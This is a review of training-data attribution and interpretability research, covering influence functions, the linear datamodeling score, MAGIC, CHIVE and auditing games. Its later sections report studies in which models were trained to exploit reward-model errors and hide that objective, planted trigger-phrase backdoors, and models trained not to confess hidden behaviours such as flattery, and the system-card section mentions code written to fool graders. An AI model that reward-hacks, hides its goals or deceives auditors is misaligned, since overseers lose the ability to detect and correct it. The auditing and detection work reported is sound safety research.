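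The formula assumes that training has reached an exact minimum of the loss, which rarely happens with neural networks. The Hessian of a model with a billion parameters has 10¹⁸ entries, so methods such as TRAK, TrackStar and EK-FAC replace it with a smaller approximation. Bae and colleagues showed that the result estimates something other than the effect of retraining. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), which uses influence functions to study how models learn grammar, therefore treats a score as the response to giving a sentence more weight, not as a direct forecast of retraining without it.

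Andrew Ilyas and colleagues proposed datamodels in 2022. To build one, researchers train many models on random subsets of the data, record each model's output, and fit a linear function with one coefficient per training example, much as *ContextCite* does with the sentences of a prompt. This doesn't require a Hessian, but it takes a great deal of computing. Because the datamodel is fitted to these models, testing it requires models trained on other subsets.

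### The linear datamodeling score

Scores from either approach can be added up, so the same test works for both. Researchers draw random subsets of equal size from the training data. For each subset, they add up its examples' scores to forecast the model's output, then train a model on that subset and measure the actual output. The linear datamodeling score (LDS) is the rank correlation between the forecasts and the measurements, and researchers usually average it over many test examples.

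Here is a calculation for a single test example and five subsets:

| Subset | Forecast rank | Observed rank | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| D | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| E | 5 | 4 | 1 |

The squared differences add up to 4, and the rank correlation for n subsets is

1 − 6 × 4 / (n(n² − 1)) = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8

A score of 1 means the forecast order was exactly right, and random orders score 0 on average. Of the 120 possible orders of five subsets, eight would score 0.8 or more, so a random order would score that high about 7% of the time. Researchers therefore use more subsets. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025) uses 50, each containing half of the training data.

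The score depends only on order, so a method could get a perfect 1 while forecasting changes a hundred times too large. Zero is also just the score expected by chance, which is a weak baseline.

### Noise from retraining and from small samples

Training the same network twice on the same data gives two somewhat different models, because the parameters start at random values and the examples arrive in a random order. An attribution method can't forecast this variation, which lowers its score however good it is. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, work out by how much. Let λ be the variance of the output due to retraining noise, divided by the variance due to the choice of subset. If the researchers train R models on each subset and average their outputs, then

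measured correlation = true correlation / √(1 + λ/R)

The formula is exact for ordinary correlation and approximately right for rank correlation. Vary and colleagues estimated λ in three common test settings, and from their estimates we can calculate what a perfect forecaster of the average output would score:

| Model and data | λ | 1 run per subset | 5 runs | 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 3.43 | 0.48 | 0.77 | 0.92 |
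| GPT-2 on WikiText-2 (encyclopedia text) | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| BERT on QNLI (question answering) | 0.19 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

A method that scored 0.45 would be nearly perfect on CIFAR-10 with one run per subset but mediocre on QNLI. Scores from different datasets, or from studies with different numbers of runs, are therefore comparable only after correcting for the noise.

Averaging more runs reduces the noise but takes a lot of compute. Vary and colleagues instead train as few as two models per subset, use the differences between them to estimate the noise variance, and subtract it. They could reproduce the score given by the usual average of five runs per subset with two to five times fewer retrainings.

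Using few subsets also biases the score. On average, the rank correlation in a small sample is closer to zero than the true value. The correction for m subsets is

((m + 1) × ρ − 3τ) / (m − 2)

where ρ is the rank correlation and τ, called Kendall's tau, is the share of pairs that both lists put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. In the five-subset example, eight of the ten pairs agree and two disagree, so τ is 0.6 and the corrected score is (6 × 0.8 − 3 × 0.6)/3 = 1.0. That looks absurd for a forecast with two mistakes in it. But the correction is only right on average, and it is meant for scores averaged over many test examples, where chance errors tend to cancel but the bias remains. On CIFAR-10, with the score averaged over 2,000 test images, 32 subsets with the correction were as accurate as 96 without it.

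### MAGIC

Researchers can also remove retraining noise. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) fixes the starting parameters and the order of the examples, so that two training runs differ only in the data removed. It therefore forecasts how one particular model would have turned out, whereas earlier methods forecast how a new model would behave on average if trained on different data. When a model has done something odd, people often want to know about that particular model.

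Their method computes the slope exactly instead of approximating it with a Hessian. It goes backward through the training run, computing at each step how the weight of each example used there affected the final output. Adding up an example's contributions across all steps gives its influence on that output. The forecast for removing a set of examples extends the slope in a straight line, as in the example with three numbers.

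Ilyas and Engstrom tested this in three settings: a ResNet-9 trained on CIFAR-10, GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia text, and Gemma-2B fine-tuned to follow instructions. They removed random sets of examples, retrained, and compared the forecast loss on test examples with the actual loss. When they removed 1% of the CIFAR-10 images, MAGIC had an LDS of 0.96, against 0.25 for the earlier methods. On Gemma-2B, its LDS was 0.97, while the earlier methods did no better than guessing. MAGIC's forecasts were also about the right size, while those of TRAK and EK-FAC had the wrong order of magnitude.

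Part of the gap on CIFAR-10 may come from the setting, because TRAK and EK-FAC were built to forecast average behaviour. By the calculation above, even a perfect forecast of the average would correlate with single runs at only about 0.48. The figure doesn't apply exactly here, because Vary and colleagues trained on random halves of the data and let the random choices vary between runs, but it suggests that 0.25 is less of a failure than it looks.

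MAGIC's accuracy declines as the share of data removed grows from 1% to 20%, as one would expect from a linear approximation of a nonlinear effect. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reports a later test that averaged results over ten differently seeded CIFAR-10 models and found scores of 0.91 with 1% of the data removed and 0.78 with 5% removed. For a small language model fine-tuned on children's stories, the score was above 0.99 in both cases.

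The method has two practical limits. First, it requires smooth training, meaning that small changes in the weights don't change the slope abruptly, and many standard training procedures aren't smooth. Researchers can often find a smooth variant, but the forecasts then apply to a model trained with that variant. Second, each output needs its own pass back through training, which takes three to five times as long as training the model. A pass for one CIFAR-10 image takes about 15 minutes on a single processor, and a thousand images require a thousand passes.

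Chen and colleagues reduced the computation by tracing combinations of outputs together. With 500 test images and only 50 passes, their best method for this purpose, SPELL, reached an LDS of 0.34. They also built MAGE, a method designed to reproduce MAGIC's influence scores as closely as possible. MAGE's scores were much closer to the exact ones, with a relative error of 0.49 against SPELL's 0.84, but its LDS was only 0.24. The error measure gives most weight to the test images with the largest influence scores, while the LDS counts every image equally. So even if MAGIC's scores are accepted as correct, which method is more accurate depends on the measure used.

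### Larger language models

The LDS can require hundreds of retrainings, which makes it infeasible for large language models. Jiao and colleagues' *DATE-LM* uses tasks that need fewer. In one, each method picks 100,000 documents from a collection of web text, and a billion-parameter model trains on them briefly. The implied forecast is that these documents will improve the model more than others would. At the earlier of two stages of training, models trained on random documents averaged 46.7% on seven benchmarks, and the best attribution method raised this to 47.8%. At the later stage, a classifier that picks educational text did best, with 50.6% against 49.8% for random documents. Comparing gradients gave 50.3%, no better than a keyword search, and took about 11 times as much computing.

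The forecasts did worse when Jiao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on examples chosen to help with MMLU, a set of exam questions. The model scored between 59.4% and 60.9% when trained on three random selections. It scored 58.4%, below all three, when the gradient comparison chose the examples, and 60.0% when a more elaborate method called LESS chose them. It scored 62.4% with a method that does no attribution and only compares the model's internal representations of the texts.

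In another task, the researchers hid fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 harmless ones and used each method to rank the examples. They scored the rankings by average precision, on which 1 is perfect. With Llama 3.1 8B, LESS scored 0.63, but 0.37 when the harmless data included polite refusals of harmful requests. WildGuard, a classifier trained to spot unsafe text, fell only from 0.83 to 0.82. The attribution methods apparently responded to the style of the unsafe examples, which the refusals share. This result alone doesn't show that the attributions were wrong, since a refusal could in principle influence unsafe behaviour. When Jiao and colleagues retrained models without the 30 examples that LESS ranked highest, the models did become safer.

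Using the FTRACE-TREX benchmark, Yu and colleagues removed the documents that each method ranked highest for a set of facts, retrained the model eight times with different random seeds, and measured how much less often it got the facts right. With the standard formula and the largest number of documents removed, accuracy fell by 8% for TRAK and 30% for EK-FAC. Both methods had missed documents that mattered, because accuracy fell further with the gradient formula that had also helped in the tests on imaginary functions. The usual loss gives almost no gradient for a word that the model already predicts confidently, even if that word states the fact in question. The new formula replaces that loss with the negative log-odds, which removes the factor that makes this gradient so small. With it, removing the documents TRAK chose lowered accuracy by 40%.

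### Different meanings of removal

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* that "the effect of removing an example" can refer to several quantities, and that many disagreements between methods come from this. Two methods that estimate different quantities can disagree even if both are exactly right. To define one of these quantities, a researcher has to specify a behaviour (such as the loss on a test example, or the score the model gives the right answer), an intervention (removing the example, or changing its weight) and a training process (starting again, or adjusting the finished model).

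To show this, Li and colleagues needed a case in which they could compute the answers without relying on rough approximations. They used a simple classifier of clothing photographs whose training has only one best solution. They then ranked 1,000 training examples by influence, changed one part of the question at a time, and measured how well the new ranking agreed with the old:

| Rankings compared | Kendall's tau | Overlap of the top 5% |
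|---|---|---|
| Removing the example, or adding a tiny weight (10⁻⁵) | 0.98 | 94% |
| Removing the example, or adding a larger weight (10⁻¹) | 0.77 | 59% |
| Effect on the loss, or on the right answer's score | 0.41 | 79% |
| Training for one more step, or for five | 0.96 | 91% |
| Training for one more step, or settling at a new optimum | 0.04 | 38% |

The last row matters most in practice because methods that compare gradients correspond to one more training step, while influence functions correspond to reaching a new optimum. The two rankings were almost unrelated even for this very simple model. For a small neural network, where exact answers are harder to get, the rankings for removing an example and for adding weight to it were also almost unrelated, with taus of −0.05 and 0.06.

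The LDS tests one version of the question, namely how a model behaves when trained on a random subset of the data. A method with a low LDS may be inaccurate, or it may accurately estimate a different quantity. Researchers can tell which by also comparing the method's estimates with the exact value of the quantity it is meant to estimate, as Bae and colleagues did.

The choice of behaviour also had a large effect on the results of a realistic task. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 science questions, 500 of which taught it to give a wrong answer when a certain phrase appeared in a certain context. The trained model did so 81% of the time. They then used several methods to look for the 500 examples. TracIn, which adds up gradient comparisons from different points in training, had an average precision of 0.48 when they measured influence on the loss for the whole response, and 0.87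 when they measured influence on the score of the answer itself. Averaging over all the words in a response, which includes an explanation as well as an answer, probably obscured the part that was wrong.

A model retrained without the 500 examples that the better version of TracIn ranked highest gave the planted wrong answer only 5.3% of the time. Removing exactly the 500 examples that planted this answer gave a rate of 5.0%. Three other methods, including TRAK, found few of those examples, and removing the examples they selected barely changed the model's behaviour.

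### From random subsets to named documents

People who use attribution usually want to know about a few documents. A publisher may ask whether its articles taught a model some fact, or an engineer may want to find the ten training examples behind a bad answer. A high LDS is not enough reason to trust a method on such questions, because the score tests predictions about random subsets of the training data.

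Suppose a model has 10,000 training examples. Nearly all of them have a tiny effect on some output, raising or lowering it by 0.01, but five documents raise it by 0.1 each. If we train on random halves of the data, the tiny effects add up to a variance of about 10,000 × 0.01² × ¼ = 0.25. The five documents add only 5 × 0.1² × ¼ = 0.0125. A method that gets every tiny effect right and gives the five documents a score of zero will have a correlation of

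√(0.25 / 0.2625) ≈ 0.98

with the retrained models. Its LDS is nearly perfect, and it has missed the five most important documents. Removing all five would lower the output by 0.5, about as much as the output typically varies between random halves, and the method forecasts no change at all. A method that gets the five documents right and gives everything else a score of zero has a correlation of only about 0.22, but it is the one the publisher needs.

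Real effects may be spread differently. A method that gets thousands of tiny effects right is also unlikely to miss the large ones unless it has a specific flaw, such as the standard formula's neglect of words that the model already predicts confidently.

Adding up scores for individual documents also misses interactions between them. Suppose two documents state one fact, two others state a second fact, and a model can answer a question only if it knows both. The model can answer after training on four of the six possible pairs of documents. By symmetry, all four documents should get the same score, so any method that adds scores makes the same forecast for all six pairs. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) points out that the LDS evaluates only such sums, and it therefore tests separately whether a method finds the interactions. MAGIC's high scores suggest that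 interactions matter little when a random 1% of the data is removed. They could matter much more when someone removes every document on one subject, because documents that duplicate one another then disappear together.

The brittleness test is more direct. Researchers remove the examples that a method ranks highest for one output, retrain the model, and check whether the output changes. This is the right kind of evidence for a claim about specific documents if they also use a good baseline. Random removal is too weak a baseline. In one test in *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints*, even scores computed from an untrained model did better than random choice.

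*LoRIF* (2026) tests single removals. It selects 50 training examples at random before computing any scores, retrains the model without each one, and compares the effects with the forecasts. It keeps the starting parameters and data order the same in each pair of runs and averages over several seeds, because noise can otherwise easily hide the effect of one example. Choosing the examples beforehand prevents the method's scores from influencing which forecasts are tested. But 50 random examples will seldom include the few that matter most for a given output, so a study of named documents needs both kinds of removal.

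Researchers can also start from the documents. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained one model on a full training set and another on that set with every sentence of a given kind removed, such as those with reflexive pronouns ("The boy hurt himself"). If only the first model preferred "himself" to "herself" in a test sentence, it had presumably learned this from the removed sentences. They could then check whether influence functions picked out those sentences. They did this for four points of grammar and for facts about the world, with models trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens.

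On average, the examples with high influence were relevant to the test sentence, but they did not always have the property in question. How often they did depended on the property, the size of the model and the method. This is evidence against reading a high score as a sign that the model learned the property from that example, but not necessarily against the scores themselves. Sindlinger and colleagues describe earlier work in which researchers removed all phrases like "a beautiful five days" from the training data, and the models still learned the construction from related ones. A sentence without the property may therefore have taught the model something about it. In such a case, removing all the documents that seem responsible would not remove the behaviour, and a publisher whose articles state a fact could not assume that a model trained without them would fail to reproduce the fact.

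### Whether the retrained models shaped the method

Retraining normally happens after a method is invented, but this doesn't guarantee that it tests a genuine forecast, because researchers can still adjust the method's settings. If they retrain 50 models, try several settings, and report the one with the highest LDS, they have fitted the method to those 50 models, which are then no longer use-novel evidence for it.

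A method's settings can greatly affect its score. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution*, varied the settings of several common methods and measured the LDS with 50 retrained models. One setting is the regularisation, a small quantity added to the Hessian so that it has a usable inverse. Raising it from 0.0001 to 0.01 tripled the score of one influence-function method. A new method that scores three times as high as an old one may therefore do so only because it was better tuned. The best settings also differed between datasets, so a setting tuned on one can't be relied on for another. For example, computing the scores from the model after five rounds of training worked best for handwritten digits but poorly for photographs.

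Tuning also resolved a puzzle about TRAK, which compresses gradients to save memory. Its developers had found that keeping more detail in the gradients lowered the LDS. Wang and colleagues found that the regularisation had been too low for the more detailed gradients, and that with a suitable value, more detail gave better forecasts.

Wang and colleagues propose a way to choose the regularisation from the original model alone, without retraining. This saves computation, and because the retrained models aren't used to make the choice, they can serve as a fair test of the method. The selection procedure is less independent of them, since the researchers derived it partly from how the LDS behaved in their own experiments. New datasets would test it better than the benchmarks used in those experiments.

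Vary and colleagues have published their retrained models' outputs, including those of 12,000 CIFAR-10 models, so other researchers can compute an LDS without training anything. These outputs will predate any new method, but they can still be use-novel if the method's developers don't use them until it is finished. The danger is that developers can now easily try a hundred settings on them. Tuning on some of the subsets and testing on the rest would give a fair score for CIFAR-10, but it wouldn't show how well the method works on other datasets with the same settings.

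The successful removal of Qwen3-8B's planted behaviour also needs this check. Li and colleagues tried four methods with four measures of behaviour each, and TracIn with the answer's score was the best of the 16 combinations. They then repeated the search for the examples responsible for the planted behaviour on two other models. On Gemma 2 9B, the same combination had an average precision of 0.86, almost as good as before. On Llama 3.1 8B, which had learned the planted behaviour less well, its average precision was 0.46, lower than the 0.63 achieved by simply comparing the model's representations of the texts.

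## Forecasting whether an edited prompt changes the answer

Rerunning a model on an edited prompt takes far less compute than retraining it, so researchers can test thousands of forecasts this way. An explanation of one answer usually implies something about the answers to similar questions. If a model answers that eagles can fly, and its explanation is that all birds can fly, a reader will expect it to give the same answer for penguins. If it then answers that penguins can't fly, the explanation has misled the reader about the model.

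Counterfactual simulatability is the degree to which an explanation helps an observer forecast a model's behaviour on altered inputs. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, measured it for explanations that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote of their own answers. Earlier studies of written explanations had people forecast the answer being explained, which the explanation could give away. Chen and colleagues instead had language models write related questions, and paid annotators to judge what answer, if any, the explanation implied for each one. On yes-or-no questions, the models gave the implied answer about 80% of the time. In one mismatch, GPT-4 explained that a bacon sandwich would be hard to find in Casablanca because people in Morocco seldom eat pork, but answered that pork belly would not be hard to find there. Explanations that people found more plausible did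 not lead to better forecasts, so training models to write explanations that people like may not improve forecasts.

The 80% figure has no baseline, and annotators might have guessed many of the answers without an explanation. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* supplies a baseline by having language models forecast each answer both without the explanation and with it. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses a similar two-phase design with human users as well as language models. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* then divides the improvement by the largest improvement possible:

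(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise accuracy from 70% to 79%, they achieve 0.09/0.30, or 0.3, of the possible gain. The paper tested 18 models on questions such as whether a patient has heart disease, and made the altered questions from real records that differed in at most two features. Explanations raised accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, which was 11% to 37% of the possible gain. But 5% to 15% of the explanations led all five forecasting models to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue and kill four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. But when the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve into the men.

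### ALMANACS

These studies tested explanations that models write about themselves. For attribution methods, *ALMANACS* (Mills, Su and colleagues, 2023) cites a 2020 study of human users by Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal and describes its results as mixed to weak. Human studies are slow and expensive, so Mills and colleagues built a test in which GPT-4 makes the forecasts.

The researchers made the test's yes-or-no questions by filling blanks in templates on 12 topics, including moral dilemmas and hiring decisions. They avoided questions with a correct answer, because an explanation could improve GPT-4's forecasts on those by teaching it the subject, without revealing anything about the model. For each new question, GPT-4 saw ten similar questions with the model's answers, and forecast the probability that the model would say yes. Except in the control condition, each example also came with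 an explanation from one of four methods. Two were attribution methods, attention and Integrated Gradients. The third showed a similar question that the model had answered differently, and the fourth was the model's own account of its reasoning. The new questions included phrases that never appeared in the examples, so copying the answer to the closest example would often fail.

Mills and colleagues measured error by how far the forecast probabilities were from the model's own, with zero for a perfect match. Without explanations, the average error was 0.10 for the model Flan-Alpaca and 0.08 for Vicuna. With explanations, it was 0.09 to 0.10 for Flan-Alpaca and 0.08 to 0.10 for Vicuna, so no method reliably beat the control.

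To check whether GPT-4 could use a good explanation, the researchers replaced the language model it was forecasting with a simple formula and wrote helpful explanations by hand. A vague description of the formula reduced the error from 0.54 to 0.30, and a full list of its weights reduced it to 0.16. Ten people also made forecasts for a sample of the questions. No method clearly beat the control overall for them either, although some explanations helped them on hiring decisions.

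Flan-Alpaca and Vicuna were small models, with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* found that the smallest models tend to write the least useful explanations, which may be why Flan-Alpaca's and Vicuna's explanations of themselves did not help in *ALMANACS*. But model size can't explain the failure of attention and Integrated Gradients in this way, since neither depends on how well a model can describe itself.

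### CHIVE

In August 2026, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues published *Would This Change Your Answer?*, which tests newer tools. To find naturally arising behaviours whose causes nobody knew in advance, they built CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), a system in which language models run the experiments.

CHIVE starts by running a target model, such as Google's Gemma-3-27B, on thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots, and collecting 30 responses to each. Next, an investigator model, Claude Opus 4.6, reads the responses and flags unexpected behaviour. It also writes a yes-or-no question that another model can use to check any response for the behaviour. The investigator then edits the prompt in about 10 to 15 ways, collects 30 new responses to each version, and measures how often the behaviour occurs. Finally, a judge model scores how well these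 experiments support the investigator's explanation, and CHIVE keeps only the investigations with high scores.

One investigation concerned randomNum(max, min), a function in a piece of animation code. The function multiplies a random fraction by max, rounds down and adds min. With the values 10 and 2 it returns a whole number from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9. Gemma made this kind of error in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigator renamed the parameters to a and b, the error appeared in only 1 of 30. The original names apparently led Gemma to treat max as the upper limit, even though the code showed the arithmetic.

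Karvonen and colleagues turn such experiments into claims that a particular edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. They label a claim true if the edit moved the rate by at least 50 points and false if it moved the rate by at most 15. They discard results in between. The main experiments on randomNum fall on both sides:

| Edit to the prompt | Responses with the error | Change in points | Label |
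|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26 of 30 | | |
| Rename max and min to a and b | 1 of 30 | −83 | True |
| Ask the model to find bugs | 13 of 30 | −43 | Discarded |
| Rename max and min to upper and lower | 17 of 30 | −30 | Discarded |
| Add a comment explaining what the parameters do | 22 of 30 | −13 | False |
| Remove the surrounding code | 28 of 30 | +7 | False |

The gap between the thresholds guards against noise. If a behaviour occurs half the time, the difference between two batches of 30 responses has a standard error of about 13 points, so a measured change of 30 points could easily come from a true change of 20 or 40.

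The false claims are hard to dismiss, because each describes an edit that the investigator thought might matter. The labels come from counting responses, so they don't depend on whether the investigator's explanation was right. Karvonen and colleagues take up to two true and two false claims from each investigation. They remove claims with a vague mechanism, edits that change several things at once, and results that fail to repeat. This filtering and some balancing of true and false claims left 1,294 of the 4,433 claims about Gemma.

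### Three tools and a reader of the transcript

The researchers then tested whether three interpretability tools help a forecaster judge these claims. All three read activations, the patterns of numbers inside a model as it processes text. An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about activations. A natural-language autoencoder writes a free-form description of an activation. A sparse autoencoder lists the features active at a chosen word, with a short description of each.

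The forecaster was Claude Opus 4.8. In the baseline condition, it read only the transcript of the conversation and the claim, and gave a probability that the claim was true. In the other conditions, it could also make up to five calls to one of the tools. The score was the AUROC, which is the chance that the forecaster gives a randomly chosen true claim a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect forecasts score 1. Karvonen and colleagues repeated the test with GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as forecasters:

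| Available to the forecaster | Opus: accuracy on true claims | Opus: accuracy on false claims | Opus: AUROC | GPT-5.5: AUROC | Gemini: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 73% | 74% | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Activation oracle | 69% | 76% | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Natural-language autoencoder | 63% | 81% | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 66% | 77% | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

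(The accuracy figures for the activation oracle and the sparse autoencoder are approximate, and follow from the share of Opus's answers that each tool changed.)

No forecaster did better with a tool than with the transcript alone. Opus's overall accuracy was about 73% without a tool and between 71% and 73% with one. Gemini did considerably worse with the two autoencoders than without them.

The tools also did not improve forecasts for another target model, Qwen3-8B, or on the full set of 4,433 unfiltered claims about Gemma. When Karvonen and colleagues varied how many calls the forecaster could make and how many words each call covered, the change in AUROC stayed between −0.012 and +0.004. Rewriting the prompts by hand did not help, nor did having Claude Fable 5 search overnight for better prompts and settings. When Qwen3-8B was allowed to reason in writing before it answered, the transcript-only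 AUROC rose to 0.87, but the tools still added nothing. They also gave no uplift in the cases where the transcript left the forecaster unsure, which is where a tool should help most.

A tool can't improve a forecast that is already as good as possible. Nobody knows the limit for this task, but another experiment suggests there was some room for improvement. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and a much larger model, Qwen3.5-397B, to forecast how edits to a prompt would change their own behaviour. On new, unfiltered claims, the trained models had a higher AUROC than Opus reading the transcript, by 0.015 for the smaller model and 0.033 for the larger. On filtered claims, the trained models only matched Opus.

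This training did not seem to give the models special knowledge of themselves. Llama-3.1-8B learned to forecast Qwen3-8B's behaviour from the same data just as well as Qwen3-8B did. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* found evidence of such knowledge, because models' explanations of their own answers led to better forecasts than explanations by other models that gave the same answers. Karvonen and colleagues also found that their target models' ordinary explanations did not improve forecasts before training. They suggest that the difference in tasks may explain the contrast, since classifying a patient from a short list of features is quite different from making an odd mistake in a long conversation.

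### What the readings contained

Each tool changed between 8% and 16% of Opus's forecasts, usually towards predicting that the edit would make no difference. These changes lowered accuracy on true claims and raised it on false ones, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

To see why, the researchers examined the natural-language autoencoder's descriptions for 479 claims where the edit did change the behaviour. The descriptions usually mentioned both the behaviour and the part of the prompt that mattered, but they stated that one caused the other for only 3 claims (0.6%). This was not simply because Opus chose the wrong words to examine, because the figure rose only to 1.2% when the researchers searched the descriptions of every word in the transcripts.

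Weaker clues were more common. A judge model that did not know the labels found at least one description supporting the proposed cause for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones. Forecasting the labels from these clues alone gave an AUROC of 0.60, but adding them to the transcript-only forecast improved it by just 0.001, so nearly all their useful information was already in the transcript.

In one case, the autoencoder's descriptions misled the forecaster, Opus. A user asked what goals people set on the streaming site Twitch, and Gemma looked up the goals of a channel called "xqc", which the user had not mentioned. The name appeared in the prompt only as a default setting for an unrelated function. Changing that setting stopped Gemma from choosing the channel, so Gemma had copied the name from there. But xqc is also a famous streamer, and the descriptions were about listing famous streamers.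 After reading them, Opus lowered its probability that the edit would change the answer from 0.56 to 0.32.

In another case, Gemma wrongly explained a fragment of code as a trick to prevent compiler optimisation. The fragment came from the output of a decompiler, a program that reconstructs source code. Opus at first expected Gemma to explain the fragment differently if the surrounding output was removed. But the autoencoder's descriptions never mentioned decompilers, which suggested that Gemma had memorised the wrong explanation. Opus raised its probability for the correct prediction from 0.25 to 0.72.

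### Auditing games

Karvonen and colleagues chose these types of tool because such tools had succeeded in auditing games, in which investigators look for a behaviour that someone has deliberately trained into a model. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit errors in reward models, which score a model's outputs during training. They invented 52 such errors, one being that reward models give higher scores to recipes containing chocolate, and trained the model on made-up documents describing the errors. They also trained it to hide what it was doing. Four teams who knew none of this then investigated the model.

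The three teams that had the model's parameters and training data all found its hidden objective. One researcher found it in 90 minutes by entering a sentence about an AI model with concerning behaviours and looking at which sparse autoencoder features the sentence activated, one of which represented biases in reward models. A team that agreed not to use sparse autoencoders succeeded after about 10 hours of work. The fourth team, which could only send prompts to the model, failed after more than 70 hours.

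The game is weak evidence for sparse autoencoders in particular, because the team that failed had neither the model's parameters nor its training data. Marks and colleagues also found that the fastest team could have simply searched the training documents by meaning instead of using an autoencoder, although autoencoders did better than such a search in some other uses.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) made a more systematic comparison across 56 models. Each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in discussions of policy. A Claude Haiku 4.5 agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and succeeded if any of its ten final guesses described the behaviour. It succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary conversation alone.

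Tools that read or altered the models' internals helped with only some models. Sheshadri and colleagues had created half of the models by training on documents about the behaviour, and the other half by training on conversations that demonstrated it. They then used a weaker or a stronger method to train each model not to confess. With the weaker method, the tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% for models trained on documents, but hardly changed it for models trained on conversations. With the stronger method, the tools reduced success by 3.5 to 3.8 points. The best tool overall used another language model to write many fragments of text for the target model to continue, and did not use the target's internals. It raised the overall success rate to 58.0%.

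Karvonen and colleagues write that tools like theirs clearly helped in auditing games, but *AuditBench* supports a weaker claim. Activation oracles helped with some behaviours, while sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on average for any group of models. One exception was a model that was selectively sceptical of AI regulation. The agent discovered this in 1 of 16 attempts by conversation alone, 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder and 14 of 16 with an activation oracle.

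### Possible reasons for the difference

A behaviour planted by narrow training often leaves traces unrelated to the current prompt. Karvonen and colleagues give the example of a model trained to keep a word secret. An investigator can read which concepts are active just before the model starts its answer and look for one that appears nowhere in the conversation. In CHIVE, the cause is usually a feature of the prompt, so the forecaster learns almost nothing new from seeing that the feature is active. The *AuditBench* results fit this account, because the tools helped most with models trained on explicit descriptions of their behaviour. But those models were also the easiest to investigate by other means.

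The tasks also differ. An auditor has to think of the hidden behaviour, whereas a forecaster in CHIVE judges whether a suggested cause is the right one. A tool that is too unreliable to settle a question might still suggest ideas worth testing. Karvonen and colleagues doubt that such suggestions help much in explaining a particular behaviour. They took four cases in which researchers had used a natural-language autoencoder to find a cause, described only the behaviour to two older Claude models, and asked for five guesses at the cause. In every case, the cause was among the first three guesses at least 60% of the time. The descriptions did not mention the cause, but they were written after it was known, which may have made guessing easier.

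Another possible reason is that CHIVE allowed the tools only to read activations. Karvonen and colleagues excluded methods that alter activations, because changing the model's internal representation of a prompt comes close to running the experiment that the forecaster is supposed to predict. The rule is reasonable for a forecasting test, but it excludes a major use of interpretability. For example, replacing the Texas features in Claude 3.5 Haiku was informative because the researchers changed the model's internals and observed the result. The causal connection may also lie in the model's parameters and circuits, where a tool that reads only activations could not find it, or in the activations, where better tools would reveal it. The experiment does not establish which of these explanations is correct.

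CHIVE also favours forecasters who read transcripts. Its labels come from editing prompts, so every cause it finds must be visible in the prompt. One of the researchers makes this point in a comment on *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, a forum version of their announcement. He expects interpretability to be most useful where behaviour alone can't answer the question, for example when a model avoids causing harm only because it has recognised a test, or gives answers with flaws too subtle for people to notice. He still considers CHIVE a fair test that the tools could have passed, so he now has less confidence in them.

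He says tools could have helped, for example, with a prompt that asked Qwen3-8B to choose two programmes from a list of 14 and write a story about them. The model chose *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 responses and gave the programme's popularity as its reason. When the researchers moved the programme from the top of the list to the bottom, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 responses. A tool might have revealed that the programme's position was unusually prominent in the model's activations. Another commenter suggested that such behaviour may come from simple correlations in the training data, with little internal processing for a tool to detect.

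### Claims in system cards

When developers release a model, they often publish a system card, a document describing how they tested it. In its system cards, Anthropic uses interpretability tools to investigate questions such as whether a model privately recognised that it was being tested. Usually, no later experiment shows whether the tool was right. In their post about CHIVE, Karvonen and colleagues discuss what their results mean for this practice at Anthropic, where three of the four work.

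They point out that most of CHIVE's behaviours are simple, such as coding mistakes and odd choices in stories. System cards deal with more sophisticated behaviour, such as writing code to fool an automated grader, which the model may represent more clearly. System cards also tend to describe what a model knew or believed, and evidence of such a state can be valuable even if it doesn't help forecast anything. The readings in system cards may also be unusually specific or surprising, so they could contain more information than the average reading in CHIVE.

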